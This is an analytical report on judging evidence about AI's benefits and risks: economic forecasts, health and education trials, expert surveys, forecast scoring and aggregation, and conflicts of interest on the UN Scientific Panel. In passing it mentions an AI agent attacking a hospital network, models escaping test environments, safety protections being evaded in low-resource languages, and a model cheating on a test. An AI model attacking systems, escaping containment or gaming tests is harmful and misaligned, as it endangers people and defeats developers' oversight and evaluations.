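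The formula also assumes that the economy goes on doing the same tasks, only more cheaply. High forecasts instead assume that AI takes over nearly all work, including the research that produces further improvements. They depend on machines being able to replace people even in the last few tasks, because any work left to people limits the overall gain. If AI did 80% of a job instantly and people took as long as before over the other 20%, the job would get only five times faster. AI would have to do 90% of the job to make it ten times faster.

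Growth on that scale would not necessarily make most people richer. In the full-automation scenario, real wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once AI does about 80% of tasks. If output rises tenfold and workers receive 6% of it, they have the same income as before (10 × 6% = 60% of the old output). With a smaller share, workers as a group are poorer than before, unless they own some of the machines or governments redistribute the gains.

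The Panel also cites a large forecasting exercise involving economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters. The Panel's main text gives the median forecast, about 1.2% a year by 2030, as AI's contribution to American productivity growth, but its footnote gives the same figure as total productivity growth, only part of which would come from AI. If AI contributed 1.2% a year, it would add about 13% to productivity over ten years, many times the lowest forecast. If 1.2% is the total, the forecast could be quite close to the usual growth rate.

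According to the same footnote, most of the disagreement remained when experts considered the same scenario for AI progress. They disagreed about how the economy, especially labour markets, would absorb the technology. Better measurements of AI capability would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

Optimists say large gains have not yet appeared in national statistics because firms first have to spend money on training, data and new ways of working. Measured productivity can therefore stagnate or dip before it rises, a pattern that economists call the productivity J-curve. Electricity and computers both followed something like it. But weak results today are also consistent with a technology that will never deliver much, so anyone who relies on the curve should say which statistic will rise, by how much and by when. Likewise, a clean safety record is consistent with both a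 safe technology and one whose harms have yet to appear, so anyone who predicts such harms should be equally specific.

### Are patients and pupils better off?

Health offers some of the best evidence of AI's benefits, because medicine has long required trials. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in the MASAI trial to ordinary breast screening or to screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, and a second radiologist read only the riskiest ones. Radiologists in the AI group had a 44% lower reading workload and found 29% more cancers than those in the ordinary group.

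These results address the first of the four claims but provide little evidence on the last, because some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. The team therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors find between two screening rounds and which earlier detection should reduce. The rate was 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that screening with far less work was no worse. The trial has not shown that fewer women die. A ministry could adopt the system before this is known, since delay can also do harm, but it should not announce on this evidence that AI saves lives.

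In education, AI can improve students' results while they use it but lower them when they later work without it. The Scientific Panel describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, and those who used a tutor that gave hints and led them through the reasoning did 127% better. The students then took a test without any help. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, according to the paper on the experiment, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025).

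The Panel presents the tutor as the experiment's success, and the tutor's safeguards did largely remove the harm. The tutor improved students' performance in practice by 127%, but on the final test they did about as well as students who had no AI. A company could truthfully have advertised the 127% improvement, and an education minister would have had no reason to doubt it unless they asked how the students did without the tool.

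Some programmes combine AI with something else that helps. The Panel reports that, across 12 countries, early-warning systems that trigger aid before a food crisis have improved how often and how well households eat. The aid can include cash, which improves diets without any AI. To measure what AI adds, researchers would have to compare these households with others that received the same cash based on older forecasting methods.

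### Evidence from rich countries

Most of the studies above come from rich countries. The Panel noted in July that economic evidence on AI mostly covers the United States and Europe, uses in English, and digital tasks that are easy to measure, while two thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere. Its second thematic brief, published in November 2026, is about what countries need to benefit from AI.

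Access is the most obvious difference. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026), which covers the brief, reports that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI between April and June 2026, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. About a quarter of the world's population was still offline. But the brief's main point is that access does not ensure a benefit. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN Innovation Network, reports large gaps in performance in many underrepresented languages. In some languages with little training data, users can also get round a model's safety protections more easily. A result from an English-speaking clinic may therefore overstate the benefits and understate the risks of using AI elsewhere.

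The Swedish trial shows that a result may not apply elsewhere even when the software works well. AI saved nearly half of the reading because Sweden pays two radiologists to look at every scan. A country with one reader per scan has less reading to save, and a country without a screening programme has none and would first have to buy scanners. Trial results can also understate the benefits elsewhere. In a village with no doctor, the relevant comparison is between an imperfect diagnostic tool and no diagnosis at all, so the tool might do more good there than in Stockholm. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in a United Nations press release that "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist." That is a reasonable summary of the evidence so far, though the evidence partly reflects where researchers have looked.

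Local evidence should be examined in the same way as any other evidence. The Panel's July report mentions a health assistant in a national app that was 93% accurate in sorting patients, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. The eight-point difference means little unless both products assessed the same kind of patients, and accuracy in sorting patients does not by itself show that their health improved. The Panel also reports that health workers in Rwanda responded positively to a tool that translates to and from Kinyarwanda, and that studies in Kenya found improved outcomes from similar support in English. The Kenyan evidence is stronger, because health workers can like a tool that does not help patients.

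Governments can do some of this checking cheaply. According to UNIN, test questions written with native speakers let a country see how a system performs in its own languages before relying on it. Few rich countries set a good example. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that 83% of member countries have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

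In its brief, the Panel advised that countries need not build frontier models, because they can adapt openly available ones or develop narrow systems for particular tasks. That is plausible, and UNIN mentions documented benefits from such systems in health and agriculture. But according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel added that this approach lets countries "sidestep many AI risks". A country that builds only a crop-disease detector does avoid the risks of running a frontier model itself, but it remains exposed to risks from models run elsewhere. For example, an AI agent could attack a hospital's network even if the hospital's country had never adopted that agent.

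## How much weight do expert surveys and forecasts deserve?

No trial can measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and no benchmark shows when AI will do most human work. Speakers quote experts on these questions, but the experts' estimates differ widely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In a survey a few months earlier, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050.

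An opinion survey measures what respondents believed when they replied. It can show how many hold a view, how much they disagree and whether their views are changing, but not whether they are right. The Danish workers who estimated how much time chatbots saved them were drawing on their own experience, which can still mislead, as it did METR's programmers. A researcher who predicts when human-level AI will arrive has no such experience to draw on.

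### What AI researchers answered in 2023

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals, about 15% of those it invited. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but people who worry about AI may still have been more likely to respond.

The best-known result is the probability researchers gave that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question. A speaker could therefore truthfully tell the Security Council that AI researchers put the chance at one in twenty, using the median, or about one in six, using the mean. In either case, the speaker would probably say "extinction" and leave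 out disempowerment, which people could survive.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) also reports answers to two other wordings of the question, which were put to other respondents. One asked about extinction or disempowerment resulting from people's inability to control AI, and its median answer was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. The two medians make little sense together as probabilities, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and cannot be more likely than all of them combined. The narrower question may have brought a vivid story to mind.

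Rewording the question moved the dates even more. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The date was 2116 when the question was about machines being able to fully take over every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The 2047 date is 13 years earlier than the one in the 2022 survey, so rewording the question shifted the forecast about five times as much as a year that included the release of ChatGPT.

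The analysts also have some influence on the results. Respondents gave only a few pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

### Newer surveys and whom they reach

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came in November 2026. The median forecast was almost three decades too late, even though the respondents knew the technology well.

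A survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reached more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries. Existential threats did not dominate the answers to its open question, "What worries you most about AI?" This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance. Answers to an open question show which concerns people already had in mind, but learning what they think of extinction requires asking about it directly.

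Results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk* put a similar question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, and the mean answer before the event began was 50.5%. People who attend an event on AI risk are not typical, and the same is true to some degree of people who answer long questionnaires about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contacted 1,090 experts by email, and only about a tenth replied. Many respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

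Who counts as an expert depends on the question. Someone who trains language models knows a lot about what the next model may do, but forecasting a catastrophe also requires knowledge of computer security, biology, and how governments behave in a crisis. Few people know all of that. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in the United States surveyed 350 foreign policy experts in 2026, and more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented. They can judge that better than computer scientists can, but they know less about whether a model can escape its test environment.

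Some surveys record preferences. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is politically interesting, but the preference depends both on how dangerous researchers believe AI is and on how much benefit they think is worth giving up, and they have no special authority on how much to give up.

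### A tournament for specialists and superforecasters

Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by giving people a reason to think hard. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute led them through four stages of forecasting and debate. It rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

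Months of argument, with prizes on offer, did not bring the two groups to agreement. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute's later adversarial collaboration did not close the gap between its participants either.

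The organisers can only reward accuracy on questions that resolve soon, because they cannot wait until 2100 to award a prize. They have to hope that people who do well on these questions are also good at long-range forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

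The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster really believes that the probability is q but reports p, the score to expect is

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is lowest when p equals q. Exaggerating to attract attention makes the expected score worse, and so does hedging to avoid embarrassment.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to results that AI later achieved. The last two columns show Brier scores calculated from those probabilities, with each result treated as a yes-or-no question.

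| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters | Specialists' score | Superforecasters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |

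The specialists and the superforecasters both did worse than someone who answered 50% every time. The specialists did better than the superforecasters, and if the four questions were independent, the results would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so the groups made something closer to one mistake than four. Counted as a single observation, the results favour the specialists by about 2.5 to 1.

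The forecasts on climate technology give another reason for caution. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists were also further off on the capture of carbon dioxide from the air. Specialists may have been more accurate than superforecasters on AI partly because they tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI but wrong for hydrogen.

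Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many questions were about rare events or slow trends, where those assumptions are hard to beat, so this result counts less against the forecasters. The median of the pooled forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

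### Why short questions say little about long ones

The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk, so these scores give a delegate little help in deciding whose view of extinction to trust. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to evaluate, partly because it takes many questions to tell small probabilities apart. Suppose one forecaster gives 5% to each of a series of disasters and another gives 0.1%. When a disaster doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.000001, a negligible difference. Even if the true rate were 5%, it would take a little over 300 independent questions for the expected gap between their average scores to reach twice its standard error. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested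 that many times.

Short-term and long-term forecasts also require different knowledge. A forecaster can use last year's benchmark score to predict next year's, but outcomes in 2100 depend on technologies and institutions that do not exist yet. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved forecasts, which found that collective predictions generally matched how often events happened. This is good evidence for forecasting as a method, but the forecasts looked only hours to years ahead, and they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

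AI programs now make forecasts too, and they have the same limitation. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, but that researchers do not yet know how their accuracy declines on other kinds of questions.

### What the expert panel says in 2026

The best current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute has run since mid-2025. It repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry figures, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Because many of the same people answer each time, a change in the results is more likely to mean that respondents changed their minds than that the sample changed.

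The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, defined as an affordable system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical job. That date is conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that they would and, if they did, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 40% by 2050, so the date at which AGI becomes more likely than not is later than 2050.

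The panel's short-term forecasts of AI capabilities already look too cautious. The median expert expected the best model to have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd, who sits on the panel, reports that he predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and that the best score had reached 94% by September. But he thinks most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

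The next survey, from May and June, covered catastrophes in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The table compares the experts' medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), with forecasts by four AI models, from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Experts, if AI progress is slow | Experts, no condition | Experts, if AI progress is rapid | Median of four AI models |
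|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

The slow and rapid columns are the most useful to a negotiator, because they show how much of the worry depends on pace. An official who expects rapid progress should not quote the 2% figure, because it averages over scenarios that the official considers unlikely. The experts answered before Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, while the AI models answered in September.

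For a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The two groups nearly agree here, although they were far apart on extinction in 2022. They also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting an initial release, because the company had already released the models. A forecast applies only to the question as it was worded, which often differs slightly from the one a government needs answered.

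LEAP's organisers have made a mistake of this kind. In their first report, they wrote that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. But the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose that scenario as the best match, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out. Someone who was certain of moderate progress but expected 23% of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected the report, which is a point in its favour.

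### How the choice of rule decides the headline

A body that has collected estimates usually wants a single number, but different ways of combining the estimates can give very different results. Suppose three experts put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The mean is about 7% and the median is 1%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 4. Multiplying them gives 1 to 395,604, the cube root of that is about 1 to 73, and this converts to a probability of about 1.3%.

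Each method reacts differently when one expert becomes more extreme.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 90% | 30.4% | 1% | 4.3% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.14% |

The mean of the experts' probability estimates is the natural choice if one of them is right and nobody knows which, but the most worried expert can largely determine the result. The median is little affected by any one extreme answer, whether it is a careless guess or a well-founded warning. The geometric mean of odds makes sense when everyone has a noisy reading of the same evidence, but a single very confident sceptic can cut the result tenfold.

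Past results don't seem to show which method of combining forecasts is best. A study of 516 combination algorithms by Christian König-Kersting and colleagues, listed by Hyndman (2026) in *Report NEP-FOR-2026-07-13*, challenges the idea that a method's performance can be predicted. An assessment body should therefore choose its method before it sees the experts' estimates, and publish the individual estimates (without names if necessary) so that others can try a different method.

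### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

Structured expert judgement is a formal method of collecting and combining experts' probability estimates. Its best-known form, the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, weights each expert's estimates by how well that expert performs on a test.

1. The organisers write perhaps 10 to 20 calibration questions from the experts' field. The organisers know the answers or soon will, and the experts do not.
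2. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The expert should think that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the low one, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the high one.
3. The organisers calculate a calibration score C, which is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would do at least this badly by chance. They also calculate an information score I, which is higher for narrower ranges.
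4. An expert's weight is C × I, or zero if C falls below a chosen threshold. The organisers then use the weights to average the experts' answers to the questions that really matter.

If an expert's ranges are perfect, about two of the true values for 20 questions should fall outside them. If four fall outside, two above and two below, C is about 0.6. If twelve do, C falls to about one in a million, and the expert has practically no influence, whatever his or her reputation. The method is designed to penalize overconfidence heavily, and it often gives one or two people nearly all the weight.

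Engineers and volcanologists have used Cooke's model for decades, and the World Health Organization used it to estimate how much disease comes from contaminated food. Its supporters cite reviews of past studies in which weighting experts by their performance usually beat weighting them equally. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen objected that it is unfair to test the weights on the same questions used to set them. When he tested them on questions he had held back, he found no clear advantage. Later tests of this kind covered more studies and were more favourable, though Cooke took part in some of them.

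A recent contest between forecasting programs fits the case for selecting the best forecasters rather than averaging them all. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below professional forecasters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Averaging in many poor forecasters lowered the score of a team of all 274 programs to 12.08 points below the professionals.

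Cooke's method looks practical for claims about the pace of AI, because benchmarks and company revenues provide new calibration questions every few months. It offers little for claims about catastrophe, where the nearest calibration questions are short-run ones. The 2022 tournament found no link between accuracy on short-run questions and views of long-run risk, so weighting experts by that accuracy would make the result look more rigorous without making it more reliable.

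### Forty experts can be worth three

Averaging removes errors that differ from one person to the next, but not errors that everyone shares. AI experts read the same papers, watch the same benchmarks and often trained in the same few laboratories. If any two experts' errors have a correlation r, then n experts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, forty experts are worth about 3.1, and 1,321 are worth about 3.3. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI forecasts, but the near-universal failure to foresee the progress in mathematics suggests that it isn't small. A large sample gives a precise picture of what a profession believes while adding almost nothing to the evidence that the belief is correct.

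The four AI models in the institute's catastrophe forecasts, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, are an extreme case. All four were trained on much the same text, no doubt including the human forecasts that people now compare them with. Even so, their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Geography adds to the problem, because people who publish at the leading AI conferences work mostly in a few countries. LEAP asks about AI's effect on the United States and weights its public sample to match the American population. An expert in Nairobi may know much more about what happens when a hospital with one technician faces a new kind of cyberattack, and hardly any of these numbers reflect that knowledge. Adding such experts would make a panel fairer and should also make its average more accurate, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the existing members.

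### When to use the numbers

An international body has good reason to use forecasts that cover the near future, can be clearly checked, and come from forecasters whose past scores are public. Negotiators have to agree on a rule before they know what AI models will be able to do when it takes effect, and a pooled forecast is usually more accurate than one person's guess. They should correct for known bias in these forecasts, which have recently underestimated AI capability. Repeated expert panels are also worth following to see how opinion is shifting, and conditional forecasts to see what would change the risk.

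An international body should not report a single probability of extinction as a finding. No track record supports such a number, the wording of the question can double it, and the method of combining estimates can multiply it by seven. The body should also keep the number out of cost-benefit calculations, where it would determine the result while appearing to be one input among many. Omitting the number does not mean treating the risk as zero. The body can instead report the range of estimates, from LeCun, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and explain which assumptions separate them. It should also reject any poll whose sponsor will not disclose the exact question, how many people were invited and how many replied.

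The Scientific Panel could start building a better record with its own members. Because of the limit on shared nationalities, they come from at least 20 countries, a much wider spread than on most forecasting panels. If each member privately answered twenty dated questions before every annual report, the Panel could publish the Brier scores a year later.

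## How should a body treat sources with a stake in the answer?

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman treats choosing between two experts who contradict each other as a practical problem for laypeople. Most delegates face this problem when they hear Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun disagree about whether people can keep very capable AI under control. They cannot work out the answer themselves, and they will have to vote before they could learn enough to try.

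Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, how others rate each expert's competence (including through degrees and prizes), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. All five help a little in judging between Bengio and LeCun, but none is decisive.

### Goldman's evidence applied to Bengio and LeCun

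Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can assess it. LeCun's claim that guardrails will bind a superintelligent system is esoteric, so a delegate can't judge the argument directly. The delegate can still watch how experts answer each other. If one rebuts every point and the other never manages to, the first probably knows the subject better. This is hard to apply at the Security Council, where LeCun and Bengio spoke nine months apart and neither had to answer the other. Even in a real debate, Goldman warns, a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than they are, and AI companies can afford excellent coaches.

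Counting the experts on each side works only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman showed this with Bayes' rule. When experts A and B both believe a claim, the odds that it is true should be multiplied by

[P(A believes it | true) / P(A believes it | false)] × [P(B believes it | A does, true) / P(B believes it | A does, false)]

Suppose A is three times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. If B checked the claim separately and is equally accurate, their agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by nine. If B simply follows A, the two of them count for no more than A alone. B also adds nothing by repeating only 40% of A's opinions, as long as B is no more likely to repeat the true ones than the false ones.

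flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a personal blog, accuses the Scientific Panel of ignoring this problem. According to the post, the Panel's account of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos rests on two Anthropic web pages and an article from Mozilla, which was taking part in an Anthropic programme. The blog calls this an entirely closed circle. That is a bit too strong, because Mozilla can tell whether a flaw that somebody reports in its own software is real. But the UK AI Security Institute had also tested the model that April, on a simulated network of its own, and would have been a better second source.

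A body can't use prizes to choose between Bengio and LeCun, because they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Official appointments have a further weakness, because an outsider can't tell whether several institutions judged a scientist separately or later ones relied on the first. Kahl (2026) points out in *One Expert, Many Seats* that when the British government made Bengio chair of the International AI Safety Report, it presented his seat on a UN advisory board as one of his credentials.

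Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the astronomer was right. LeCun's statement in December 2024 that AI systems "cannot really reason or plan" turned out to be a poor guide to AI in 2026. But nobody can safely wait to see whether people will lose control of AI, and accuracy on short-run questions has so far been almost no help to forecasters in deciding whom to believe on long-run ones.

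Experts' interests are often easy to find out. LeCun worked for Meta when he briefed the Council. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that raises money for AI safety research. Goldman advises trusting the unbiased expert more if only one of the two is biased, but this doesn't help when both have a stake in the answer.

### Who gains from which answer?

Companies gain when people believe that their products are powerful and safe. They can also gain from some warnings, because a model that seems dangerous also seems impressive, and because strict rules tend to cost small competitors more than large ones. A company's warning is therefore not necessarily an admission against its own interest.

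Industry also pays for much of the research that might contradict it. Tony Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) argues that this money steers research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. A body can't solve this problem just by avoiding people from industry. Companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so most people with first-hand knowledge of frontier models have been paid by a company.

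Former employees are an attractive alternative because they know a company from the inside and no longer depend on it. Euronews (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, had warned in an open letter that "the world is in peril", and that Zoe Hitzig, formerly of OpenAI, had "deep reservations" about its strategy. Giving up a well-paid job is some evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Sharma's warning also covered several crises besides AI, and the phrase quoted here is too general to check.

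Safety researchers also need money, and governments and philanthropists are more likely to pay for work on a danger that looks serious. In Britain, the Alignment Project had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic donors by February 2026 and funded 60 projects, according to Kahl. Bengio leads one of them at LawZero, which received a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months. The money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. Bengio also sits on the programme's advisory board, which the government says has no role in choosing grants. The government did not answer the part of a House of Lords question that asked what interests the board's members had declared and whether any had to stand aside. Kahl presents these as questions for the institution and makes no allegation against Bengio.

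Reputation can bias people who receive no money. A professor who has told audiences for ten years that AI is dangerous, or that it isn't, will find it embarrassing to change sides. Goldman worried most about a bias that a whole field shares, because it also biases the field's agreement and credentials. A research community that competes for funds may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders without anyone lying.

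States want growth, advantage or restraint, depending largely on whether they are ahead or behind in AI. A leading country gains from hearing that rules would be premature, while one that is behind may gain from rules that slow the leader or make it share. When the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel, China urged it to treat help for countries with little AI capacity as a "core issue", and Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). The American delegate objected to "the nontransparent way" of choosing members and said that authoritarian regimes might influence international bodies, the Inquirer reports. Guterres said that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office had reviewed the candidates independently.

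### Why an interest does not refute a claim

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. The conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may have an innocent cause, such as companies paying to study their most promising drugs, but suppose all of it is bias.

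The table shows how much each kind of study should change a reader's mind if the reader starts by giving a drug a 50% chance of working. It uses invented figures, in which non-profit studies favour 94% of drugs that work and 30% of those that don't, while company studies favour 99% and 91%. If half of all drugs work, these figures reproduce the study's overall results.

| Who paid for the study | Chance the drug works after a favourable report | Chance it works after an unfavourable report |
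|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | 76% | 8% |
| Drug company | 52% | 10% |

A drug company's praise for its own drug is very weak evidence of its effectiveness, but it doesn't make the drug any less likely to work. If the company reports bad results, that report is almost as credible as anyone else's, because the company had every reason to withhold it. Similarly, a delegate should give much more weight to an AI developer's report that its own model cheated on a test than to the developer's assurance that the model is safe.

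A source's stake in a claim can become irrelevant if outsiders can check the claim themselves. Anthropic had a great deal to gain from announcing that its AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer can check every step of the proof. Several independent checks had confirmed it by the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic had just as much to gain from the finding that it was improving its models twice as fast as before, but it redacted the key evidence, so outsiders have to rely on METR.

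### The Scientific Panel's own interests

In a June 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article, Oweke questioned whether the Panel could stay independent of large technology companies, because four of its 40 experts work mainly for American technology companies. Oweke added that some of these companies face accusations of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the four experts: Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford. Oweke has a background in the dispute too, having negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

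Counting only American companies leaves out other ties. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, though he now directs a Chinese laboratory. Some members are close to governments. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. No member's entry lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer, but Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and the Panel's first brief was about OpenAI's agents.

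The UN General Assembly's limit of two members per affiliation stops a single company from dominating the Panel but does not limit industry as a whole, since twenty companies could in theory have filled all 40 seats. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have excluded people with direct ties to industry or government from the core committee, but allowed up to three specialists with industry ties in each working group. That seems the better design, because the Panel could still ask company scientists how training works without giving them a say in the final conclusions.

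The UN's published approach relies on disclosure. According to the UN's *FAQ*, Panel members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings. The Panel's July report adds that each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Kahl writes that the UN assessed declarations of interest before nominating members and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal from a subject.

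These are real protections, but outsiders can't see most of them being applied. The Assembly's resolution requires donations to be public and members to disclose their interests, but it does not require anyone to publish those disclosures. A reader of the brief on OpenAI would want to know whether the member from Microsoft took part in writing it. A secret recusal may protect the finding, but readers can't take it into account when deciding whether to trust the brief.

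Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made the fullest case in July, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. In its report, the Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology industry. The Panel does not give the amounts or conditions of their support, or the split between money and help in kind. Tucker and colleagues also found no declarations of individual members' interests and no account of how the Panel chose its priorities. They noted that its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They stressed that none of this is evidence of capture and that they did not doubt those members' integrity.

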